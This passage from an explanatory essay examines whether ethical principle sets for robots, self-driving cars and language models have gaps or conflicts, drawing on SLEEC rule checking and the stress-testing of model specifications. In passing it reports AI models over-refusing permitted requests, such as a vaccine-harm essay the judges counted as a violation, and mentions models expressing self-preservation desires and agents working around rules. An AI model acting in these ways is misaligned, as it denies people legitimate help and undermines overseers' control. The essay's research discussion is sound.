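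Industry respondents to Britain's call for evidence argued that these rules were enough and that the government should not add to them. Others worried that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. The ten principles are a modest response to this worry, since a reviewer using them would notice if a safety case never mentioned emergency services. The manufacturer still has to show that its case covers every important hazard. The motoring federation FIA was also cautious about the vote. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

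Britain's consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Department for Transport, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The government appears not to have published its response by early December. It plans to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Until both Houses approve a statement, the minister cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle under the Act, however good its safety case.

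## How can a set of principles be tested for gaps and conflicts?

A public consultation finds a gap only if a reader notices it. Readers can easily miss a problem that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances, such as the delivery robot caught between two people on a narrow pavement. Researchers have developed more systematic methods. If engineers can rewrite the principles as formal rules, a program can search for situations in which the rules fail. If the principles are too loosely worded for that, as they are for language models, researchers can generate many hard cases and see where systems trained on the same principles behave differently.

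### Rules that a program can check

The most developed formal approach uses SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced these rules in 2022, along with a method for writing them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) summarises the method. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others choose high-level principles, list what the robot can sense and do, and write a preliminary rule. They then look for conflicts and refine the rule until they find no more.

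To turn a principle into a rule, the team needs a proxy for it that the robot can observe. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The principle is respect for the user's autonomy, and the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot detects through speech recognition. The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support when it finds the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent.

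Every SLEEC rule has the same basic form:

when X then Y, unless Z.

X is an event, such as a request or an alarm, sometimes with extra conditions. Y is something the robot must or must not do, often within a time limit. Z is a defeater, a condition that cancels the rule, and it can come with an alternative response. A rule can have several defeaters.

"Unless" is less clear than it looks. Troquard and colleagues argue that "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" means only "if the user is dressed, open the curtains". It leaves the robot free to do anything when the user is undressed, including opening them. A writer who wants the curtains to stay closed has to add "in which case do not open them". The full version of this rule has two exceptions. When the user asks for open curtains, the robot opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains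 why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In logical form, the rule has three parts:

- request and dressed → open the curtains
- request, undressed and not highly distressed → keep them closed and explain
- request, undressed and highly distressed → open the curtains

After a request, the user can be dressed or undressed, and highly distressed or not. The rule's three parts cover all four combinations, so it always determines what the robot should do with the curtains.

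### Three rules that conflict

The principles for the delivery robot might become these three rules, perhaps written by different people:

1. **Leave a way past:** when the robot blocks a wheelchair user, then it backs up or, failing that, drops off the kerb.
2. **Keep clear:** when the robot blocks a wheelchair user and somebody is close behind it, then it does not back up.
3. **Keep off the road:** when the robot blocks a wheelchair user, then it does not drop off the kerb.

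If nobody is behind the robot, it can back up and keep all three rules. If somebody is, it has four options:

| Backs up? | Drops off the kerb? | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 and 3 |

Every option breaks at least one rule, although any two of the rules are compatible.

The conflict for rule 1 is situational, because it arises only when somebody is behind the robot. The conflict for rule 2 is vacuous, meaning that whenever rule 2 applies, the robot must break at least one rule.

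Adding a defeater to rule 1 removes the conflict. The rule now ends "unless somebody is close behind it, in which case it asks that person to step back". The robot can then stay where it is, ask for room and follow all three rules. It needs a loudspeaker to ask, so the repair changes the hardware as well as the wording. The repair also creates a gap. If the person behind does not hear the request, the robot can trap the wheelchair user indefinitely without breaking a rule.

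### How a solver searches for problems

Checking four options by hand is easy, but real sets have dozens of rules with deadlines, and the number of possible sequences of events is enormous. A satisfiability checker is a program that takes a list of constraints and tries to find a case that meets them all or prove that none exists. Earlier tools for SLEEC rules could detect some conflicts and redundancies, but one of them compared rules only in pairs. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that considers the whole set and looks for more kinds of problem. It works with histories, which are timed sequences of events and sensor readings.

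| Problem | What the checker looks for | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A history in which a given rule applies and the system keeps every rule | None exists |
| Situational conflict | A situation with no rule broken so far, but from which every continuation breaks one | One exists |
| Redundancy | A history that keeps all the other rules but breaks this one | None exists |
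| Over-restriction | A history that keeps every rule and achieves a stated purpose | None exists |
| Insufficiency | A history that keeps every rule but in which a stated concern still arises | One exists |

The test for insufficiency is an automated search for a counterexample. Write L(R) for the histories that the rules R allow, and L(c) for those in which a concern c arises. The rules are sufficient to prevent c if and only if

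L(R) ∩ L(c) = ∅,

meaning that the two sets have no history in common.

For the repaired pavement rules, the concern might be that the robot blocks a wheelchair user's way for 30 seconds or more. The checker would return a history in which the robot asks for room once and then waits. The team could add a rule that the robot calls its remote operator after ten seconds, but the checker would still find a history in which the wheelchair user is stuck, because no rule for the robot can make the operator answer. The team would have to accept that risk or keep the robot off pavements too narrow for a wheelchair to pass it.

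The over-restriction test catches rule sets that are safe only because they prevent the system from doing its job, such as rules that never let a delivery robot leave the garage. In one of Feng, Townsend and colleagues' examples, a care robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot fulfil the purpose of staying with the user for at least half an hour.

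*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules first, because they can hide gaps. To find a gap, the checker searches for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but still allows a concern to arise. Where rules conflict, no sequence obeys them all, so the search finds nothing and the rules look sufficient when they are actually contradictory. Redundancies come last because they are the least serious problem and because conflicts can make rules look redundant when they aren't.

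### Deadlines and hidden conflicts

Time limits make conflicts harder to see. Calinescu and colleagues' care robot has these two rules, among others:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule is sensible by itself, but the rules can conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call within three minutes of the fall, but it may not call until four minutes have passed. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

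The second rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could not call for help when the user most needed it. The repaired rule bans calling without assent only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user responds.

The repaired rules can still conflict if the robot delays the fire call. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot has not yet called when the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. The one-minute ban then lasts until 150 seconds after the alarm, 30 seconds past the deadline for the fire call. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but neither rule requires it to.

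### What the checks found

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that detects tree diseases, and a system that makes self-driving cars give priority to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand before using the tool, then judged whether each problem it reported was real.

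| Problem | Confirmed | Dismissed as spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The confirmed problems in the table add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, perhaps because the six spurious ones were subtracted twice. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the tool, reports 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The exact total is unreliable, but by any of these counts, many problems survived a careful review. The tool took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop for each case study.

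The conflicts would have been hard to find by reading the rules, because each involved two or three of them and arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 sensed conditions had particular values. None of the conflicts were vacuous, which suggests that people are much better at noticing rules that can never work than at noticing conflicts between rules that usually work.

Insufficiency was the most common problem and appeared in all nine case studies. Accordingly, 60% of the teams' changes added new rules, 23% refined existing rules, 10% deleted rules and 7% merged them.

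The rule writers co-authored the paper but did not help build the tool, and no comparison group tried to find the problems without it. However, the teams started from systems whose developers had already resolved many issues, so an early draft might contain more. Kolyakov and colleagues later tested a new version of the tool with four people, who all resolved problems faster when it hid irrelevant sensor readings. The new version still helped little with filling gaps, especially when it listed many rules that might be relevant.

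### What a clean result leaves open

The checker can find a gap only if somebody has written down the relevant concern. In all 38 confirmed gaps, the rules failed to prevent something the team had already identified as a concern. If nobody on the delivery robot's team thinks of white canes, the checker will report nothing about them. The checker can establish that the rules deal with the listed concerns, but line 4 of the robot's safety case also requires evidence that the list is complete.

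People also have to decide whether a reported concern is a problem. One team discussed at length whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. The answer depends on how much weight to give safety and the patient's freedom, which a solver cannot calculate.

The checker is also limited because it treats event names as unrelated symbols. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of a device that must both mute notifications and send the user a warning when the battery is low. A person sees the conflict immediately, but the checker misses it unless someone states that muting and warning are incompatible. The same limit can cause false alarms. Unless someone states that backing up clears the way, the checker would report that the pavement robot had trapped a wheelchair user even when the robot had reversed as it should.

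Feng, Marsso and colleagues get this background knowledge by asking a language model to suggest how the terms are related. For example, GPT-4 correctly suggested that muting contradicts warning. A separate program removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent, and the stakeholders review the rest. This should catch many obvious relationships, but a conflict can still go unnoticed if it depends on a relationship that both the model and the stakeholders miss.

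The search for situational conflicts is also incomplete by design. The 2024 version of LEGOS-SLEEC looks only for situational conflicts in which other obligations already block a rule's response when the rule comes into force. Any conflict it reports is real under the rules as written, but finding none does not prove that the rules are consistent.

Checking the rules for gaps and conflicts is separate from checking that a robot follows them (possession). Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot whose designers accidentally made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A different tool compared a model of the design with the rules and found a sequence of events in which the robot kept fetching pasta ingredients and called for help after five minutes, instead of within the required four.

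### Enforcing the rules while a system runs

Engineers can also add a separate program that enforces the rules during operation. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one for a robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The program monitors conditions, determines which of nine SLEEC rules apply, and sends the robot tasks that override its plan. In 750 simulated situations, it produced the expected obligation every time. The delay it added averaged 76 milliseconds and never exceeded 104.

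The time to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluating a set as large as the biggest in Feng, Townsend and colleagues' case studies took about 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, though the prototype did not yet enforce time limits.

The perfect score shows that the program applies the rules faithfully. It does not show that the robot can recognise the conditions, because the test software supplied them, and it does not show that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. One rule about exercise sessions illustrates the problem. When the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, with these exceptions in order:

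1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In the formal version, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. A patient who hurts a shoulder but completes every repetition is therefore shown the next exercise, and this would pass the tests. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and say that the robot's main program should deal with severe physical problems. This division of work is reasonable if somebody checks that the main program handles them.

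The same sentence could produce different behaviour in another tool. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, one true exception cancels the basic rule, so an injury alone would stop the robot from moving on to the next exercise. Formal notation makes rules more determinate only when everyone uses the same definition of "unless", so a certifier should ask which definition a system's tools use.

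Run-time enforcement also depends on the rules being complete. De Sanctis and colleagues define an ethically acceptable state as one in which no rule requires action, assuming that the set covers every relevant principle. If no rule covers a harmful state, the program classifies that state as acceptable. They acknowledge this risk and interviewed four experts to look for omissions. One expert contributed a rule for patients who complain of being tired. However, all four had published research on SLEEC approaches, and no patients or nurses took part.

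Conflicts can also appear when people change their minds. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient withdraws consent to some of the tracking while it is under way, the monitoring goal still requires that tracking, and the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC found this conflict before anyone used the system.

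Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that no fixed set of rules can anticipate such changes. They want systems to negotiate between people's preferences during operation, within limits set by law and safety requirements. For example, how much a survey drone may disturb wildlife could depend on the season and on what local people think. They present no experiments. Their proposal would also make approval harder, because a certifier would have to assess the negotiation method as well as the rules it might produce.

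### Hard cases for language models

Companies that train language models write specifications of how the models should behave, but most of this text is too open-ended to translate into "when X then Y". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead tested a specification by looking for disagreement among models. If several models trained to follow the same document respond very differently to the same request, the document probably doesn't settle how they should respond.

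They generated and scored the test cases in five steps:

1. They started with 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three language models wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. They also wrote slanted versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.
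3. Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated classifier then matched each real answer to a point on this scale.
5. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more.

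In one scenario, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph with no caveats stating that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A model can follow the request exactly or protect the company from a bad decision, but it cannot fully do both.

If six models score 1 and the other six score 5, the disagreement score is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. If one model differs by five points from eleven identical ones, the score is about 1.4. The measure therefore detects splits between groups of models better than single outliers, which the researchers analysed separately. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most models.

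To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, the researchers checked the answers of OpenAI's five models against OpenAI's own specification, which they describe as the only detailed one then available to the public. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges. Each read the whole specification, the request and the answer, and classified the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer was flagged if most of the judges classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

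| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that violations are 5 to 13 times more frequent where models disagree, counting only cases in which all five answers were flagged. The lower figure is 5.1% divided by 1.1%, or 4.6, and the higher one compares the scenarios with the most disagreement (9.7%) and the least (0.7%). Cases where five different answers all fail are the most revealing, because the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. But they are a small minority even where the models disagree most.

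The researchers read the flagged cases and found contradictions in the specification. It instructs models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to restrict dangerous information. When a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, a model breaks one of these instructions whether it helps or refuses. The researchers also found that the specification was too coarse in places. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges passed all the responses.

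Regulators could use the same method on physical robots by running several makers' control software through the same simulated streets. On the narrow pavement, one robot might reverse towards the person behind it while another drops into the road. The difference would show that their shared principles do not settle what to do there, even before anyone had decided which robot was right.

### Judges that disagree and models that agree

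The judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another counted the omission as an inaccuracy.

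Zhang and colleagues treat such disputes as further evidence that the specification is unclear, which is plausible. But the disputes also make the violation rates less certain, so the trend is more reliable than any particular percentage. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the 5,000 answers in the comparison, while each of the others flagged about 36%. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the share with all five answers flagged rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer.

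Agreement between models does not show that a specification is sound. In one case, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges found that they had all broken instructions to present any point of view and treat no topic as off limits. The judges could detect this shared failure because the specification covers the subject. If a concern were missing from the specification, the models and the judges, the method could not reveal it.

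Such a shared omission is quite likely because language models learn from similar text, and here the same few companies' models wrote the scenarios, answered them and judged the answers. The list of values came from conversations with one company's models, so it might not include concerns that users rarely raise. Safety measures also blocked many dangerous requests while the models were writing scenarios, which left biological and chemical risks under-represented.

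Tests that force a choice between values can also make a weak preference look like a firm one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues showed this with 24 language models in another paper called *Mind the Gap* (2026). When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to questions about abstract values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. For one large Llama model, allowing these answers raised the correlation between its stated values and its choices in specific dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This problem is probably smaller in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the models wrote free answers and could compromise. Even there, a large difference in scores does not prove that either model has a settled priority.

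### Can one general principle replace the list?

A single broad principle might work better than a long list that has gaps and contradictions. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and developers use those judgements in training instead of relying only on people's ratings. The researchers compared principles against specific behaviours, such as expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, with one that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

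The largest models generalised well from the single principle. They became harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm, and the researchers concluded that both general and detailed principles were useful.

The experiment resembles a redundancy check, because the researchers removed the specific principles and looked for a change in behaviour. It also has the same weakness as the formal checks, since the researchers could measure only the kinds of behaviour they had thought of. The models had probably learned a good deal from their training text about what people consider good for humanity, so they could supply much of the detail that the principle left out. A delivery robot that runs on hand-written rules has no such knowledge, so "do what's best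 for humanity" would not help it choose between reversing and dropping off the kerb.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 study called C3AI found that results depend on how abstract and specific the principles are and whether they are worded positively or negatively. The patterns were opposite for base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and models that developers had trained further. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best list for one model will suit another. Adding detail does not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's specification has granular rules and worked examples, yet Zhang and colleagues found requests for which none of the company's five models gave an answer that most of the judges would pass.

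## Can any list of principles be complete?

Searching for gaps and conflicts can improve a list of principles, but some philosophers think no list can ever be complete. Their best-known arguments come from medical ethics and moral philosophy. Engineers have a similar problem with hazards, because they cannot list those that no one has thought of.

### Headings without a theory

In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics, which PRAISE later borrowed. They coined "principlism" as a critical name for the approach. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) reconstructs their argument, which they developed further with Charles Culver. On their view, a genuine moral principle is shorthand for a theory, so someone unsure how to apply the principle of utility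 can go back to utilitarianism. They argue that the four principles come from several incompatible theories and that no theory connects them, so an unsure doctor has nothing to go back to. They therefore call the principles chapter headings, which are useful reminders of what to consider, but "when guidance is needed, they are of no use".

Justice is the clearest example. The critics argue that it requires attention to distribution but doesn't specify which distributions are fair. A city that applied it to the grocery fleet would notice that one district bears 45 times the risk of another, but would not know whether that is too much or whether five times would be acceptable.

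The critics also complain that beneficence and respect for autonomy mix rules with ideals. A moral rule forbids causing harm, and everyone can follow it all the time. An ideal, such as helping people in need, is admirable, but nobody can help everyone at once. A certifier can refuse to approve a robot that breaks a rule, but cannot refuse one for doing too little good until somebody has decided how much is enough.

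In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp concedes much of this. He describes the principles as abstract starting points and says that he and Childress have always insisted on specific rules as well. But he adds that "no system of guidelines", whether made up of principles or rules, could reasonably anticipate every conflict.

The critics' alternative supports him. It has general rules, such as "do not kill", and a two-step procedure for hard cases. People first describe the case using only facts that everyone could understand, then ask whether they would want everybody to know that such conduct was allowed. The conduct is strongly justified if all of them would, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they disagree. Suppose the question is whether a delivery robot may drop off the kerb to let a wheelchair user pass. Wheelchair users might well say yes and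 cyclists no. The conduct would then be classed as controversial, and an engineer still would not know what to program.

Even a procedure that always gave an answer would need something from outside the list. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that people cannot specify or balance principles without an account of what is good and bad for human beings, and that principlism lacks one. For example, a city choosing between autonomous fleets cannot weigh a lone traveller's unease in a shared shuttle against a large family's convenience without a view of how much each matters.

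These objections count much more against determinacy than against coverage. A list of principles, like a set of chapter headings, can cover a whole subject even if nobody can work out from it what to do.

### Considerations that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises a more radical objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists hold that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Dancy's first example is about perception. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for somebody who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The red appearance now supports the opposite belief, rather than being outweighed by other reasons. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same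 way. Being considerate usually makes an act better, but wiping a torturer's brow while he works is no better for being considerate.

For example, the grocery robot is usually right to stop when a person is close, but when it did so on the dropped kerb, it trapped a wheelchair user in the road.

Defenders of principles can reply by adding exceptions. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless they are immoral or somebody forced you to make them", and so on until nobody can think of another exception. Dancy objects that the resulting principle is no longer a reason for acting, only a guarantee that it contains one. He may be right about moral reasons, but his objection matters little for engineers' lists, because certifiers want a guarantee.

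The problem is more serious if the list can never be finished. In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan defends the "uncodifiability thesis", that nobody can write a finite list of the exceptions to moral principles. One of his arguments is that facts can combine in infinitely many ways, and any combination might change what matters morally. But a short rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the formula for the grocery robot's stopping distance covers every speed. The argument therefore also requires that the exceptions follow no pattern a finite rule could capture. Furlan gives the example of kind acts, which may have no non-moral property in common, in which case somebody who did not already understand kindness could not pick them out from a description of the facts.

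If Furlan is right, no finite rule picks out exactly the acceptable systems. But a set of principles can still be sufficient if it excludes every unacceptable system, even if it also excludes some acceptable ones. A regulator who cannot define considerate behaviour could still limit robots to 2 mph and to very wide pavements, and accept that this excludes some acceptable robots. A particularist would answer that caution can also be wrong, as stopping was on the kerb. This objection matters less in a fenced warehouse, where designers control most of what a robot meets and may be able to find nearly all the cases where normally good behaviour becomes wrong, than on a public pavement, where they don't have that control.

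Particularists can still learn from earlier cases, which show what might matter in a new one. Certifiers could do the same by keeping a file of incidents, such as the mobility scooter user's collision with a robot in its "fail-safe state", and checking each new robot against it. This method is limited because, as Beauchamp points out, nobody can decide which features of an old case are relevant without already accepting some principle or rule.

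### What medicine has and AI lacks

In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt questioned whether principles that had worked in medicine would work for AI. He identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- **Common aims and duties of care.** Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interests. The maker of a delivery robot has no comparable duty to pedestrians, who are not even its customers.
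- **Professional history and norms.** Doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and trainees learn the results.
- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Hospitals, for example, have established procedures for obtaining consent.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly enough can lose the right to practise.

Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. His argument means that medicine's experience with the four principles is weak evidence about how they will work for robots, but it does not show that the principles are wrong or that any are missing.

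Accountability has improved in places since 2019. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a named organisation to take responsibility for every authorised vehicle, though pavement robots have no equivalent. The lack of proven methods is harder to fix. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, complains that institutions publish requirements for AI but often don't provide the technical methods needed to implement and validate them. He says that safety-critical systems typically need a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. By the same calculation as for road deaths, demonstrating this rate would take about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand machines running day and night.

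Medicine is also a weaker model than Mittelstadt's comparison suggests. Annoni points out that a doctor who considers withholding information from a patient is advocate, arbiter and judge in the same case. The medical profession also largely drafted and approved the World Medical Association's code of ethics, which regulates doctors. Strong professional norms make it clearer what principles require, but they can settle conflicts in the profession's favour. If robot makers developed equally strong norms by themselves, those norms might favour the makers over pedestrians.

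### Narrowing a principle until it guides action

Beauchamp and Childress deal with abstract principles mainly through specification, a method from Henry Richardson's *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). To specify a principle is to narrow it, by adding details such as who, where, when and how, until it guides action in a particular context. Furlan gives Richardson's three conditions for doing this properly:

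1. Whatever satisfies the specified version also satisfies the original, if both are read as having no exceptions.
2. The new clauses add substance, rather than just creating an exception or rearranging the logic.
3. The new clauses are relevant to the original principle.

For the grocery robot, engineers could specify "respect human autonomy" in three steps (the figures are invented):

1. On the pavement, let pedestrians go where they have chosen to go.
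2. If the robot is in somebody's way, let that person make it move.
3. When somebody says "move", or presses a button within reach of a wheelchair, clear a passage 90 centimetres wide within five seconds.

Anyone with a stopwatch and a tape measure can test the robot against step 3, whereas nobody could test it against the original principle. An engineer can also trace the button back to the reason for it.

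The steps do not yet say what to do if somebody is standing close behind the robot. The engineers could resolve this conflict by adding "unless moving would endanger another person". But the robot may then stay in the wheelchair user's way, satisfying the new version without satisfying step 1. Furlan objects more generally that specification is supposed to preserve the original principle while changing its content, and he thinks it cannot do both. He is right in this example, because the new clause narrows when the robot has to respect autonomy, and not just how it does so, as the button did. That may be a sensible trade-off, but the engineers should record it as one rather than as an interpretation of the principle.

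Another developer might specify the same principle differently and make the robot move aside whenever a wheelchair comes within three metres. This would suit people who cannot speak clearly or reach the button. Clouser, Gert and Culver object that principlism has no impartial way to choose between rival specifications, so a company could pick the cheaper one and still claim to respect autonomy. Annoni thinks Beauchamp and Childress never adequately answered this objection. Trials with disabled pedestrians could show which robot lets more people past, but not how much delay to deliveries is acceptable.

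Neither version covers the robot's cameras, although filming people without their consent is also a question of autonomy. A developer would need several specifications of the same principle and an argument that together they leave nothing out. That last claim is the same as line 4 of the grocery robot's safety case, applied to one principle.

Beauchamp does not expect a list of principles ever to be fully specified. His example is a doctor who treats patients and also does research on them. One specification forbids doctors from using their own patients in research. If it turns out to be in everyone's interest for some doctors to do both, a revised version allows it, provided they tell patients about both roles and any conflict between them. He expects new circumstances to require further revisions.

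### More specific principles, or something else?

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection, which they attribute partly to Mittelstadt, that principles are too abstract to guide action. They think this is a reason to specify principles rather than abandon them. They discuss chatbots that talk to people as a friend or carer would. One common way to protect users is to list vulnerable groups, such as children and older adults, and restrict what the chatbot may do with them. Xu and colleagues argue that such a list can never be complete and that its categories overlap. In their example, a 78-year-old lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, so it is unclear which group's rules should apply.

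One proposal has seven principles for five kinds of vulnerable situation (physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational). For example, a chatbot should put accuracy before agreement when a user wants it to confirm a suspicion. When several situations arise together, the chatbot has to meet the requirements of all of them, starting with the most urgent.

The same change would help a delivery robot. A rule about "anyone who cannot get past" would cover a parent with a pram and somebody on crutches, whom a rule about "wheelchair users" leaves out. But the five situations are still a list that could be incomplete, and Xu and colleagues call it a heuristic. They also keep group membership as a reason for extra protection, because some risks to children may leave no sign in a conversation.

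In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) want software engineers to "go beyond principlism", partly because principles conflict and partly because focusing on them neglects other ethical traditions. They reviewed 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on AI agents and sorted the concerns into eight themes. The five principles that most guidelines share fit within three of these themes. Other themes, such as relationships between people and AI, have no direct counterpart among the five principles. They also ask whether developers who rely on AI to write code stop noticing ethical choices, such as how long to keep users' data.

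This is good evidence that the five common principles have gaps, but not that principles are the wrong tool, since the eight themes are headings just as the principles are. The practical advice from Cheong and colleagues departs further from lists of principles. They recommend that teams decide which choices an AI agent must refer to a person, and record who approved what. This procedure can catch a concern that nobody listed, provided the agent refers the choice and the person recognises the problem.

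### Ranking the principles

Developers can also deal with conflicts by ranking principles. In a strict ranking, which philosophers call lexical, a system satisfies the top principle as fully as possible before applying the next one.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a ranking of this general kind in a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The code aims to keep future AI under human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the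 rules. Under this ranking, if an authorised person tells an agent to stop halfway through a job, the agent should stop.

A principle of human control does not settle whose control counts. Suppose a remote operator orders a grocery robot to wait while a wheelchair user tells it to move. Both are human, and the robot cannot obey one without disobeying the other. Its designers would have to rank people as well as principles, and a rule that the operator always wins would leave the wheelchair user stuck.

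A strict ranking can also give the top principle far too much weight. If safety always comes before delivery, the robot should never leave the garage, because every trip adds some risk. Designers can avoid this by setting a sufficient level of safety, above which delivery counts again. But someone has to choose that level on some basis other than the ranking.

Ranking can even make a sufficient set insufficient. Suppose designers rank the three conflicting pavement principles, with "keep off the road" first, "keep clear" second and "leave a way past" last. A robot caught between two people then follows the ranked set correctly by staying still, which traps the wheelchair user. This robot is now a counterexample to the set's sufficiency. The unranked set excluded it by requiring robots to keep all three principles, and the designers made the set determinate by permitting it.

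Specification doesn't avoid the need to rank principles either. Furlan reports the objection that anyone who specifies conflicting principles has to decide which one takes priority, so the ranking may just be less visible.

### Searching for defeaters

Some assurance methods do not depend on a complete list of hazards. One is eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A team states a claim, looks for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or a design change. The team records any defeaters it cannot eliminate.

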